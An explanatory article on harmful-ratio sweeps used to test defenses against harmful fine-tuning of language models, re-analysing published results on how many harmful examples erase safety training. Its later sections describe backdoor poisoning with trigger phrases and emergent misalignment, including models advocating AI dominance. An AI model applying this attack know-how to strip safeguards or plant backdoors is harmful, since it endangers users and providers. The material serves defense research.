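# Harmful-data ratio sweeps in the evaluation of fine-tuning defenses

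## What is a harmful-ratio sweep, and how is one run?

A harmful-ratio sweep is an experiment that measures how much of a language model's safety training survives fine-tuning on partly harmful data. The experimenter mixes a set share of harmful examples into an ordinary training set, trains the model on the mixture, and counts how often it then gives harmful answers. The experimenter then starts over with a larger share. This share is the harmful ratio, written p, which some papers call the poison ratio. Papers that propose a defense against this kind of training commonly report a sweep as a table, with one row per defense and one column per value of p.

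The experiment imitates a commercial fine-tuning service. Developers first train a language model to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety alignment. They do this by having the model imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding the answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Some developers, including OpenAI, then sell fine-tuning of the aligned model. A customer uploads examples of the answers they want, the company trains the model on them, and the customer uses the result through the company's servers. Researchers who simulate this service mostly use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

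Fine-tuning on harmful examples, which researchers call harmful fine-tuning, can undo a model's earlier safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 to 100 harmful questions, each paired with an answer that complied. Both models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, even of kinds that the training examples did not cover. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, and the training cost less than $0.20. Ordinary, harmless training sets also weakened safety, though to a lesser extent, which is one reason a sweep normally includes a run with no harmful data (p = 0).

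*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a setting in which the user controls only the data. The provider controls the training method and its settings, and may filter or alter the uploaded data. The user need not be malicious, since an uncleaned data set can also contain harmful examples.

### The protocol

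The first step is to align a model. In *Booster*, whose settings many later experiments resemble, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) train Llama-2-7B for 20 epochs (passes over the data) on 5,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. They use the plain version, without Meta's own safety training. The reason, according to Huang and colleagues' survey, is that nobody outside Meta knows exactly how the company aligned the chat version, so a defense might work only because of some undisclosed step. Other groups start from a chat model. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) take models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions and align them again.

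Next comes the user's training set. Its set size, N, is the total number of examples. The experimenter draws ⌊pN⌋ harmful question-and-answer pairs (the brackets mean rounding down), fills the remaining places with a benign task, and shuffles. The harmful pairs usually come from BeaverTails, a public data set in which each answer carries a label, safe or unsafe. One of its questions, which *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reproduces, asks how to steal from the cash register at work. For the benign part there are three favorites:

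- SST-2, where the model labels a sentence as positive or negative;
- AG News, where it sorts news items into four topics;
- GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

The experimenter then fine-tunes the aligned model on this set, scores the resulting model on safety and task performance, and starts again from the same aligned model for the next value of p. Everything else stays fixed, including the set size, the learning rate (which governs how far each update moves the weights), the number of epochs and the batch size (the number of examples used in each update).

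Because N is fixed, raising p also removes one task example for every harmful pair added. Task accuracy can stay high even when most of the task examples are gone. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran one comparison all the way to p = 1 with N = 5,000. At p = 0.8, with 1,000 task examples left, plain fine-tuning (supervised fine-tuning with no defense, labeled "SFT" in the tables) still reached 93.8 percent accuracy on the task. At p = 1, with none left, accuracy fell to 16.9 percent.

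### The two scores

The harmful score, HS, comes from harmful prompts that the model has not seen in training. The fine-tuned model answers each one, and a classifier marks each answer as harmful or not. With M prompts,

HS = 100 × (answers marked harmful) / M.

A lower score is safer. The usual classifier is a moderation model from the makers of BeaverTails. According to Entesari and Fazlyab, it gives a probability for each category of harm, and an answer counts as harmful if the highest of these exceeds 0.4. They use 700 prompts, while *Booster* uses 1,000. The classifier misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones, so a small difference between two defenses may not be real.

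HS counts harmful answers but does not measure how bad each one is. Qi and colleagues instead had GPT-4 grade answers to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5, and reported the average grade and the share of answers that got a 5. These numbers and HS can't be converted into each other, so their results do not belong on the same axis as a sweep's.

Fine-tuning accuracy (FA) is the percentage of held-out task questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly. For SST-2 and AG News, the answer must contain the correct label, and for GSM8K, the final number must match. Some papers add AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended questions, where "accuracy" is a rating by GPT-4.

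The scores correspond to two goals that Huang and colleagues' survey adopts from earlier work by Rosati and others. Resistance means the model's harmfulness stays low after enough training steps on the user's data. Stability means the model does about as well on the user's task with the defense as without it. A defense needs both, because it can easily achieve resistance by preventing the model from learning anything. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an older method that counters forgetting by penalizing changes to important weights, is a clear example in the *Lisa* experiments. At p = 0.1, EWC lowered the harmful score from 51.6 to 41.8, but in the same run it lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 95.0 to 11.6 percent. Random guessing between two labels would get about 50 percent, so the model presumably had not even learned to answer with a label.

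The harmful training pairs, the test prompts and the classifier generally all come from BeaverTails, and the harmful examples that the defender uses to prepare the defense often do too. *Booster* gives the defender 5,000 of these. Huang and colleagues insist in the survey that the attack, the defense and the test use different examples, which rules out plain memorization, but the examples still follow the same distribution. A low harmful score is therefore good evidence that the defense works against the sort of harmful data the defender prepared for, but weaker evidence that it works against other sorts.

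### One cell in numbers

*Booster* uses N = 1,000 and p = 0.1 by default, so the fine-tuning data contains 100 harmful examples and 900 examples of the benign task. With a batch size of 10, one epoch takes 100 steps and 20 epochs take 2,000. The model sees each harmful example once per epoch, which makes 100 × 20 = 2,000 exposures to harmful examples, or one per batch on average. Shuffling distributes them unevenly, so roughly a third of the batches will contain none.

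In this SST-2 cell, the model gave harmful answers to 337 of 1,000 prompts after plain fine-tuning, an HS of 33.7. It labeled 812 of 872 test sentences correctly, an FA of 93.1. With the Booster defense, it gave 83 harmful answers and labeled 813 sentences correctly.

The same p can describe a much heavier attack. The default in *Lisa* is also p = 0.1, but with N = 5,000 and a batch size of 5. Over 20 epochs, that gives 500 harmful examples, 10,000 exposures and 20,000 steps, with an average of one harmful example in every two batches. The two papers' "10 percent harmful" runs therefore differ fivefold in exposures and tenfold in steps.

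### From counting examples to counting shares

The earliest experiments described attacks by the number of harmful examples rather than by a harmful ratio. Qi and colleagues did this, as did *Shadow Alignment*, which appeared in the same week of October 2023. Both used training sets made up entirely of harmful examples, so in today's terms p was always 1 and only N varied. *Shadow Alignment* ran a sweep over N. With 0 harmful examples, Llama-2-13B-Chat complied with none of 200 held-out harmful prompts. With 50, 100 and 500, it complied with 93.0, 99.5 and 100 percent of them.

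The first defenses introduced the harmful share. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, first posted in February 2024) considered a different user, one who wants a model for a legitimate task but whose upload contains harmful data, accidentally or deliberately. It described the upload as N examples, of which pN come from a harmful distribution, and reported HS and FA side by side for five values of p. *Lisa*, from May 2024, used the term "harmful ratio" in its description of the attack. *Antidote* and *Booster*, from August and September 2024, kept the layout, with harmful scores on the left, accuracies on the right, a first column marked "clean" for p = 0, and an average at the end of each block. All four papers come from the same group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which also wrote the survey that codified the protocol and recommended the names of the two scores.

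Other groups have since adopted the format. *Safety Anchor* (2026) has the same two-block table for a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, with p from 0.05 to 0.3. Entesari and Fazlyab keep *Booster*'s learning rate, N = 1,000, batch size of 10 and 20 epochs. Their main addition is repeating each run with three random seeds and reporting the spread.

What the papers have never agreed on is the grid, the list of values of p to test.

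| Paper | N | Harmful ratios tested | Harmful count at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vaccine* | 1,000 | 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 200 |
| *Lisa* (main sweep) | 5,000 | 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1,500 |
| *Antidote* | 5,000 | 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 2,500 |
| *Booster* | 1,000 | 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 | 200 |
| *GradShield* (2026) | 1,000 | from 0.1 to 0.9 | 900 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 1,000 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 500 |

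*GradShield*, a defense from May 2026, also uses different data. Its benign task is summarizing dialogues, and its harmful examples come from the LATharm collection instead of BeaverTails.

The choice of grid is partly a judgment about which ratios are realistic. *Vaccine* defends its low ceiling by arguing that a provider's ordinary screening would more easily catch an upload with a high harmful ratio. Entesari and Fazlyab set their main comparison at p = 0.5 because they want a strong attack. Both positions are reasonable, but the choice also affects the averages that papers quote. *Booster* reports that its defense lowers the harmful score by an average of 22.64 points across five runs, one with no harmful data and none with more than 20 percent. The same defense would have a different average on the *Antidote* grid, so an average harmful score means little without the list of ratios used.

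The other settings vary too. *Antidote* fine-tunes with a learning rate of 1e-4, ten times the rate in the other three papers from the group, to show that earlier defenses break down when the learning rate is high. The rank, which determines the number of LoRA weights, is 8 in *Vaccine* and *Lisa*, 32 in *Booster* and 256 in *Antidote*. Comparing rows within one table is therefore reliable, because they share all these settings, but comparing results between tables is much less reliable.

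### Where a defense can act

Papers classify defenses by when they intervene. An alignment-stage defense changes the provider's own safety training, before any user data arrive. Vaccine, for example, disturbs the model's internal representations during that training so that the model learns to answer safely despite the disturbance. A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the training on the user's data. Lisa alternates between training on safe answers and training on the user's data, and penalizes moving the weights far from where the previous phase ended. A post-fine-tuning defense repairs the model after that training. Antidote finds the weights that contribute most to harmful answers and sets them to zero.

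Huang and colleagues list a fourth possibility in their survey, which is to filter harmful text out of the pre-training corpus. The usual sweep starts from a pre-trained model, so it cannot easily test this.

The timing of a defense matters to a provider mainly because it determines how often the defense adds computing time. An alignment-stage defense adds it once. In the *Booster* experiments, the defense raised alignment time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours and added nothing to the fine-tuning of each customer's model. The other two kinds add work to every job, although the addition can be small. Antidote's repair took 0.04 hours after a fine-tuning run of 0.78 hours. In a sweep, the timing also determines which model the experimenter scores. For a defense like Antidote, the experimenter measures both HS and FA after the repair, so any damage the repair does to the user's task lowers FA.

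## How does an undefended model respond as the harmful ratio rises?

An undefended model usually gives more harmful answers as the harmful ratio rises, but the published curves have little else in common. Five papers report the following harmful scores for plain fine-tuning on SST-2 mixed with BeaverTails examples. A dash marks an untested ratio.

| | *Booster* | *Lisa* | *Antidote* | *Safety Anchor* | Entesari and Fazlyab |
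|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
| N | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Learning rate | 1e-5 | 1e-5 | 1e-4 | 1e-5 | 1e-5 |
| HS at p = 0 | 1.3 | 34.6 | 52.3 | – | – |
| p = 0.05 | 21.9 | 49.1 | 76.7 | 66.5 | 42.5 |
| p = 0.1 | 33.7 | 51.6 | 79.0 | 68.7 | 43.7 |
| p = 0.15 | 49.3 | – | – | – | – |
| p = 0.2 | 61.7 | 52.5 | 79.4 | 70.1 | – |
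| p = 0.25 | – | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| p = 0.3 | – | 53.6 | – | 70.5 | – |
| p = 0.5 | – | – | 80.2 | – | 54.6 |

Three of the columns start from the same pre-trained model, Llama-2-7B, and at p = 0.1 they still range from 33.7 to 79.0. They also differ in shape. In *Booster* the score climbs at every step and gains another 12 points between p = 0.15 and p = 0.2. In *Lisa* and *Antidote* most of the climb is over by p = 0.05. One way to put a number on this is the share of the whole measured rise that is already present at that point:

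share = (HS at 0.05 − HS at 0) / (HS at the highest p − HS at 0).

For *Booster* this gives (21.9 − 1.3) / (61.7 − 1.3), or about 34 percent, compared with 76 percent for *Lisa* and 87 percent for *Antidote*. The three grids end at different ratios, but the gap remains if all three stop at p = 0.2, where the shares are 34, 81 and 90 percent.

### An early plateau

Beyond p = 0.05, the *Lisa* score rises by only 4.5 points while the harmful ratio grows sixfold, and the *Antidote* score by 3.5 points while the ratio grows tenfold. The other sweep in *Lisa*, the one that runs to p = 1, was flatter still. The score stayed between 45.4 and 46.3 from p = 0.1 onward. (At p = 0.1 it was 46.2, against 51.6 in the main sweep, so the level itself is not very stable.)

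Under settings like these, almost all of the change in an undefended model happens between p = 0 and p = 0.05. Of the grids in the earlier table, only *Vaccine*'s has a point between those ratios, at p = 0.01. Tests at higher ratios mostly measure the same plateau again. They can still show whether a defense holds up there, but they reveal very little about how an undefended model reaches it.

The *Safety Anchor* sweeps begin at p = 0.05, so they may miss the whole rise. Besides Qwen2.5-7B, *Safety Anchor* tests Llama-3.1-8B, whose score goes from 67.9 at p = 0.05 to 74.3 at p = 0.3, and Gemma-1.1-7B, whose score jumps from 58.1 at p = 0.05 to 71.2 at p = 0.1 and then levels off. Without a run at p = 0, a reader cannot tell how much of a score like 66.5 the harmful examples caused. The omission matters because the clean runs in the table already differ by 51 points.

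A control in *Lisa* helps explain the plateau. Huang and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning on a Llama-2-7B that had not gone through an alignment stage. It scored 24.1 at p = 0, then 54.9, 55.0, 55.7 and 53.5 at the four higher ratios. The aligned model scores within six points of it from p = 0.05 on, and almost the same at p = 0.3. The plateau in this setup is therefore roughly the score of a model with no safety training.

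The unaligned control gained 30.8 points between p = 0 and p = 0.05, although it had no alignment to lose. Presumably the 250 harmful pairs taught it to answer harmful questions, whereas a model trained only to label movie reviews might produce a label or something irrelevant. Some of the aligned model's early rise, usually attributed to lost alignment, could have the same cause.

The harmful score depends on both the learning rate and the set size, N. On GSM8K at p = 0.2, the score for the undefended runs in *Antidote* rose from 52.8 at a learning rate of 1e-7 to 80.1 at 1e-5, and *Booster* reports a similar rise when N increases at a fixed ratio. Neither setting seems to explain why the score plateaus near 53 in *Lisa* but near 80 in *Antidote*. Both papers use N = 5,000, and even at the learning rate used in *Lisa*, the GSM8K score in *Antidote* reached 80, compared with 52.3 for the same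 model in *Lisa* at p = 0.1. The papers also differ in LoRA rank and in details of the alignment stage, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences.

*Booster*'s results look different at least partly because its runs end before the attack has taken full effect. At p = 0.1, its harmful score still seemed to be growing after 2,000 steps, when a standard run stops. In *Antidote*, one epoch on GSM8K at p = 0.2 already gave a harmful score of 76.5, and 40 epochs gave 78.7.

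When a run stops partway up the slope, its score is sensitive to choices unrelated to p. With everything else at its default, plain fine-tuning in *Booster* scored 14.8 when the benign task was GSM8K, 30.7 when it was AG News and 33.7 when it was SST-2. Changing the model moved the score further, to 25.5 for Qwen2-7B and 64.3 for Gemma-2-9B. On the plateau in *Antidote*, scores for the same three tasks were all between 77.8 and 79.6. Results from the slope are more informative about the harmful ratio, but they transfer badly to another model or task.

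In the newest baseline, the harmful score also rises with the harmful ratio, though gradually. Entesari and Fazlyab found that between p = 0.05 and p = 0.5, the score of Qwen-3.5-4B rose from 42.5 to 54.6 on SST-2 and from 47.0 to 63.7 on GSM8K. Their three seeds differ by a standard deviation of two to four points on SST-2, so the last increase, from 51.6 to 54.6, might be noise, and the curve might already be level at p = 0.25. They did not fine-tune at p = 0, but they scored the model before fine-tuning. Their alignment stage had lowered its harmful score from 43.0 to 35.0, and fine-tuning on SST-2 at p = 0.05 brought it back to 42.5.

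### Task accuracy hardly changes

Fine-tuning accuracy barely changes as the harmful ratio rises. In *Lisa*, it stays between 95.0 and 95.8 percent at all five ratios of the main sweep. In *Antidote*, the harmful score rises by 27 points between p = 0 and p = 0.2, while accuracy falls by 0.7 points, or six of the 872 test sentences. Accuracy falls slightly further, to 93.7 percent, at p = 0.5.

Entesari and Fazlyab also saw little change in accuracy on GSM8K, which is harder than SST-2. Accuracy was 66.5 percent at p = 0.05 and 63.3 percent at p = 0.5, and the standard deviation across seeds at the higher ratio was 6.4 points.

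The one large change in task accuracy is an unexpected increase. In *Booster*, accuracy on SST-2 rises from 81.5 percent at p = 0 to 91.7 percent at p = 0.05 and stays around 93 percent after that. Huang and colleagues suspect that the plain alignment stage had overfitted, so that the model refused harmless requests as well. If they are right, the harmful examples improved task accuracy by making the model refuse less. A user who compared the clean and contaminated models only on this task would have picked the contaminated one.

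A user who uploaded harmful data by accident will probably test the finished model only on its intended task. A test set of movie reviews contains no harmful requests, so an accuracy of 95 percent looks like success, and the damage stays hidden unless someone also asks the model harmful questions. In their survey, Huang and colleagues make the same point about deliberate attacks, which are stealthier because the model still performs well on the task.

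### What changes inside the model

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the rise in the harmful score, and each comes with its own measurement. Two of them use the model's loss. For n questions x with given answers y, the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ log P(y | x),

where P(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. A high loss means that the model is unlikely to produce those answers. If the answers are the safe ones from the alignment stage, L is the alignment loss. If they are harmful ones, it is the harmful loss.

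**Forgetting safe answers.** For their survey, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples for 50 epochs, until the alignment loss was almost zero. They then fine-tuned it on SST-2 mixtures with different harmful ratios (p) and measured the loss on the alignment data again. The loss increased with p, which they interpret as the model forgetting what it had learned in the alignment stage. They ran the same test on a model without alignment. Its alignment loss was high from the start and stayed level as p rose, but its harmful score still increased substantially. Forgetting safe answers therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the increase in harmful score.

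A hidden embedding is the list of numbers that a model layer computes for an input. Huang and colleagues fed the alignment data to the model before and after fine-tuning, and measured the Euclidean distance between the two sets of embeddings at the output of the attention layers. This embedding drift grew strongly with the harmful ratio in the aligned model and more weakly in the unaligned one. Because drift and the harmful score follow the same trend, the survey calls drift a "plausible reason" for the score's increase. The Vaccine defense is based on this idea.

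*Antidote* adds some support. Drift also grew with the learning rate and the number of epochs, and both drift and the harmful score fell after the repair step. But that step removes weights, which changes much more than drift, so the result does not show that drift was the cause.

In *Booster*, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on harmful data only, and separately on SST-2 only. Training on harmful data raised the harmful score and sharply lowered the loss on the harmful training examples. The loss also fell on harmful examples the model had never seen, which means that the model learned something more general than the particular answers in the training set. Training on SST-2 slightly raised the harmful loss and left the harmful score almost unchanged.

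The plots show harmful loss against training steps rather than against the harmful ratio p, so linking this account to p requires the further inference that more of the training signal comes from harmful examples at a higher p. The account still has the best causal support of the three, because the Booster defense trains the model so that a step on harmful data reduces the harmful loss by less, and the harmful score falls.

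In the same experiment, the model aligned with Booster begins fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than the model with standard alignment, yet it rarely gives harmful answers. A low harmful loss is evidently not enough to produce harmful answers, which complicates a simple version of the account. The deciding factor may be how probable a harmful answer is compared with a refusal, which neither loss measures alone.

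This evidence is mainly correlational. Training on harmful data changes the alignment loss, the drift, the harmful loss and the harmful score at the same time, so matching trends do not show which one causes the others to change.

*Safety Anchor* (2026) tested whether a model's harmful score can rise without its representations drifting further from those of the original safe model. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples and no benign ones, with a penalty on this drift across all layers. Between steps 120 and 480, drift stayed at about 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Harmless training on 500 SST-2 examples, without the penalty, produced more drift. A similar test that penalized the distance between the weights gave an even clearer result. The harmful score rose from 8 at step 60 to 73 at step 600, while the distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88.

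These results show that the amount of drift is not a reliable measure of lost safety. A model can become much more harmful without moving any farther from its safe starting point, and it can also move a long way while learning something harmless. The direction of the drift may still matter. The survey's two-dimensional plot of the embeddings shows them shifting toward one side at high harmful ratios, and a penalty on distance alone would not prevent that shift. The test also used an artificial constraint and p = 1, so drift and harmfulness may still increase together in an ordinary run, as the earlier measurements found.

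### Incorrect advice has a different threshold

Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests. It can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad data in one narrow domain behaves badly on unrelated questions. In earlier experiments, GPT-4-family models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave unsafe advice and advocated AI dominance.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for one epoch on 6,000 examples, with 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the answers incorrect. The examples covered code, finance, health and law. For every domain except code, the researchers ran separate versions with obvious and subtle errors. A language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to general questions from 1 (good) to 5 (evil), and the "evil rate" is the percentage that scored 4 or 5. Some questions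 were far from the training domain. When asked how to put out a pan of burning oil, a model trained on financial advice with 90 percent of the answers incorrect recommended pouring water on it.

In their conclusion, Ouyang and colleagues warn of a dramatic drop in both performance and safety when only 10 percent of the data is incorrect. Their own tables do not support this for safety:

| Incorrect share | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
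|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 25 and 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 75% | 9.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 46.5 |

The evil rate is zero when up to 50 percent of the training data is incorrect, and it starts to rise somewhere above that share. It stays at zero at every share for the models trained on code. The paper repeats the finance figures where the health table should be, so it gives no separate figures for health.

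Performance within the training domain follows a similar pattern. Out of 100 answers to health questions, the judge rated none as dangerous when 10 or 25 percent of the training answers were obviously wrong, 7 at 50 percent, 51 at 75 percent and 71 at 90 percent. Quality declined somewhat at 10 percent. In finance, for example, the number of "excellent" answers fell from 89 for GPT-4o without fine-tuning to 16, while "good" ones rose from 8 to 83. Ouyang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on entirely correct data, so the decline could come from the fine-tuning itself, for instance because the training answers were shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's own.

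This curve is nearly the reverse of the ones in *Lisa* and *Antidote*, where most of the damage is present at 5 percent harmful data. In this experiment, the evil rate is still zero when 50 percent of the data, or 3,000 examples, is incorrect. Differences in model, training length and scoring could each contribute. Another likely reason is that the correct financial advice in the training set directly contradicts the incorrect advice and so counteracts it, whereas a movie review labeled "positive" does not contradict an answer about how to steal a car.

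One row in *Lisa* fits this explanation. VLGuard adds harmful questions paired with safe answers to the user's data, so the model also trains on examples that counter the harmful ones. With VLGuard, the harmful score rose by 8.2 points between p = 0 and p = 0.05, compared with 14.5 without it.

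## Is the dose the share of harmful examples or their number?

An ordinary sweep cannot separate the effect of the share of harmful examples from the effect of their number, because each harmful example it adds replaces a benign one. If the harmful score rises, the cause may be the added harmful examples or the removal of benign ones that kept the score down. A wide grid makes the problem worse. Across the *GradShield* sweep, harmful examples increase from 100 to 900 while benign dialogues fall from 900 to 100.

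A provider can make a suspicious upload safer by adding harmless examples only if the share of harmful examples matters, because padding lowers the share but not the number. If the number matters, a large upload can be dangerous even when its ratio of harmful examples looks negligible, which helps an attacker who can slip in only a few.

The same difficulty arises in studies of pre-training. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models from scratch with a share ε of the training text corrupted, and measured how much worse each one predicted clean text than a clean model trained on the same amount of data. This gap roughly followed a power law, C × ε^a. Because the total amount of text was the same in each comparison, the law would fit just as well with the amount of corrupted text in place of ε. Both C and a also changed during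 training, so the share alone did not determine the gap.

### Four possible doses

Let E be the number of epochs and B the batch size. The dose could then be any of the following:

- the harmful ratio, p;
- the harmful count, pN;
- the exposures, pNE;
- the number of harmful examples per batch, which averages pB.

Training takes S = NE/B steps, and the number of exposures is S × pB, so changing one of these quantities always changes others. With E and B held constant, the possible designs compare as follows.

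| Design | Harmful ratio | Harmful count and exposures | Steps | Harmful examples per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N fixed, p raised | rises | rise | constant | rises |
| Benign data fixed, harmful examples added | rises | rise | rise | rises |
| p fixed, N raised | constant | rise | rise | constant |
| Harmful count fixed, benign examples added | falls | constant | rise | falls |

Fixing the benign data is an obvious alternative to the usual sweep, since the user's task then keeps all its examples. It does not separate share from number, though. With 900 benign examples, a ratio of 0.1 takes 100 harmful ones and a ratio of 0.5 takes 900, so a fivefold rise in the ratio needs a ninefold rise in the count. (With N fixed at 1,000, the count would rise only fivefold, from 100 to 500.)

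Only the design in the last row changes the share of harmful examples while keeping their number fixed. It still changes the number of training steps, because a larger dataset takes more steps to go through.

### Equal counts in *Booster*

*Booster* does not use that design, but one of its tables varies p with N fixed at 1,000, and another varies N with p fixed at 0.1. Some cells in the two tables contain the same number of harmful examples at different ratios. The table below lists all the cells for plain fine-tuning on SST-2 that contain harmful data, from the lowest harmful score to the highest. The step counts follow from the batch size of 10 and the 20 epochs.

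| Harmful count | p | N | Steps | Steps with at least one harmful example (approx.) | HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 500 | 1,000 | 650 | 13.6 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 21.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,300 | 33.7 |
| 150 | 0.15 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 49.3 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 61.7 |
| 150 | 0.1 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 1,950 | 63.9 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,600 | 74.0 |
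| 250 | 0.1 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 3,250 | 75.3 |

The harmful ratio predicts these scores poorly. At p = 0.1, they range from 13.6 to 75.3, depending only on the size of the set. The harmful count predicts them much better, but at an equal count, the lower share did more harm each time. With 50 harmful examples, the score is 21.9 at p = 0.05 and 13.6 at p = 0.1. With 150, it is 63.9 at p = 0.1 and 49.3 at p = 0.15, and with 200, it is 74.0 at p = 0.1 and 61.7 at p = 0.2.

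This is a re-analysis of single runs, and Huang and colleagues do not make the comparison themselves. The pattern also holds for the four defenses in the same tables: Booster, Vaccine, Lisa and RepNoise, which trains the model so that its internal representations of harmful text look like random noise. Each of the five methods, including plain fine-tuning, has three pairs of runs with equal numbers of harmful examples. In all 15 pairs, the run with the lower harmful share has the higher harmful score. For Booster, 200 harmful examples gave a score of 33.6 at p = 0.1 and 25.5 at p = 0.2. The 15 comparisons are not independent, since the methods share much of their training, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

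The gap most likely arises because the larger set brings more training steps. The run with 200 harmful examples at p = 0.1 takes 4,000 steps, twice as many as the run at p = 0.2, and the harmful scores in *Booster* were still climbing when a standard run ended. Benign movie reviews are unlikely to be harmful in themselves, since a run on 1,000 of them with no harmful data left the harmful score at 1.3. The number of exposures cannot explain the gap either, because both runs in a pair have the same number of epochs.

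There is a more specific version of this explanation. A batch with two harmful examples still produces only one update, so packing harmful examples together may waste some of them. In a well-shuffled set, the number of steps that include at least one harmful example is about

S × (1 − (1 − p)^B).

This quantity, shown in the fifth column of the table, puts all eight scores in the right order. It does the same for RepNoise. For Booster, Vaccine and Lisa, it reverses one neighboring pair, the runs with 1,800 and 1,950 such steps.

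The eight undefended runs show that the effect of the harmful examples depends on how long training lasts, which neither the share nor the count reflects. The fit does not prove the mechanism, because multiplying the harmful count by the total number of steps sorts the runs equally well, and with eight points other formulas surely would too.

### The same check on other tables

*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar comparison for a different model and task, Llama-3-8B with GSM8K. With plain fine-tuning, 300 harmful examples (p = 0.3, N = 1,000) gave a harmful score of 57.3, with a reported spread of 0.6, while 250 harmful examples (p = 0.1, N = 2,500) gave 63.2. The larger set again produced the higher score, even though its share of harmful examples was a third as large and their number was slightly lower.

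The pattern disappears once the harmful score reaches its plateau. In *Lisa*, Huang and colleagues also varied the set size at p = 0.1 and found scores of 51.0 with 200 harmful examples (N = 2,000) and 51.4 with 300 (N = 3,000). In their main sweep, 250 harmful examples at p = 0.05 and N = 5,000 gave 49.1. The run with the lower share takes 20,000 steps, compared with 8,000 and 12,000 for the other two, but its score is about two points lower. That gap may be noise, since these are single runs, but extra steps clearly no longer add much here.

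*Antidote* covers a wider range of counts at its higher learning rate. Combining its ratio sweep with its set-size table, which uses p = 0.2, gives these scores for plain fine-tuning:

| Harmful count | p | N | HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 100 | 65.5 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 76.9 |
| 250 | 0.05 | 5,000 | 76.7 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 77.8 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 79.0 |
| 600 | 0.2 | 3,000 | 80.7 |
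| 1,000 | 0.2 | 5,000 | 79.4 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 80.2 |

Sorting these runs by their number of harmful examples nearly sorts them by score, with no reversal larger than 1.3 points, but sorting them by ratio does not. The lowest and highest scores in the table both come from runs at p = 0.2, while 200 harmful examples at p = 0.2 and 250 at p = 0.05 give almost the same result. Most of the rows lie on the plateau, so they are weak evidence. The informative row is the one with 20 harmful examples, which scores 11 points lower than the one with 200 at the same ratio.

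### Diluting a fixed number of poisoned examples

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested dilution directly using backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In their main experiments, they pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text proportional to its size, and inserted documents in which gibberish followed the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents. With 250, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

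Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to a harmful-ratio sweep. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a shuffled mixture of three kinds of examples:

- ordinary instructions with helpful answers;
- harmful questions followed by the trigger, with answers that comply;
- an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger, with refusals.

The attack success rate is the percentage of held-out harmful questions with the trigger that the model answers. It depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little as the amount of clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service showed the same pattern, although that model needed more poisoned examples than Llama. The attack also left ordinary behavior intact. A Llama model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96 percent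 of the harmful questions that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it.

To summarize the Llama results, Souly and colleagues searched for a simple formula that fitted them. With n the size of the training set and β the number of poisoned examples, they obtained

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

For a success rate of 80 percent, this formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n = 1,000 and about 34 when n = 100,000. The attacker therefore needs only about four more examples when the set grows a hundredfold, and the poisoned share drops from about 3 percent to 0.03 percent. The weak dependence on n is more reliable than the exact counts, which are rough. The formula cannot give a success rate above 86 percent, although one model reached 96 percent, and Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas behave similarly over the range they tested.

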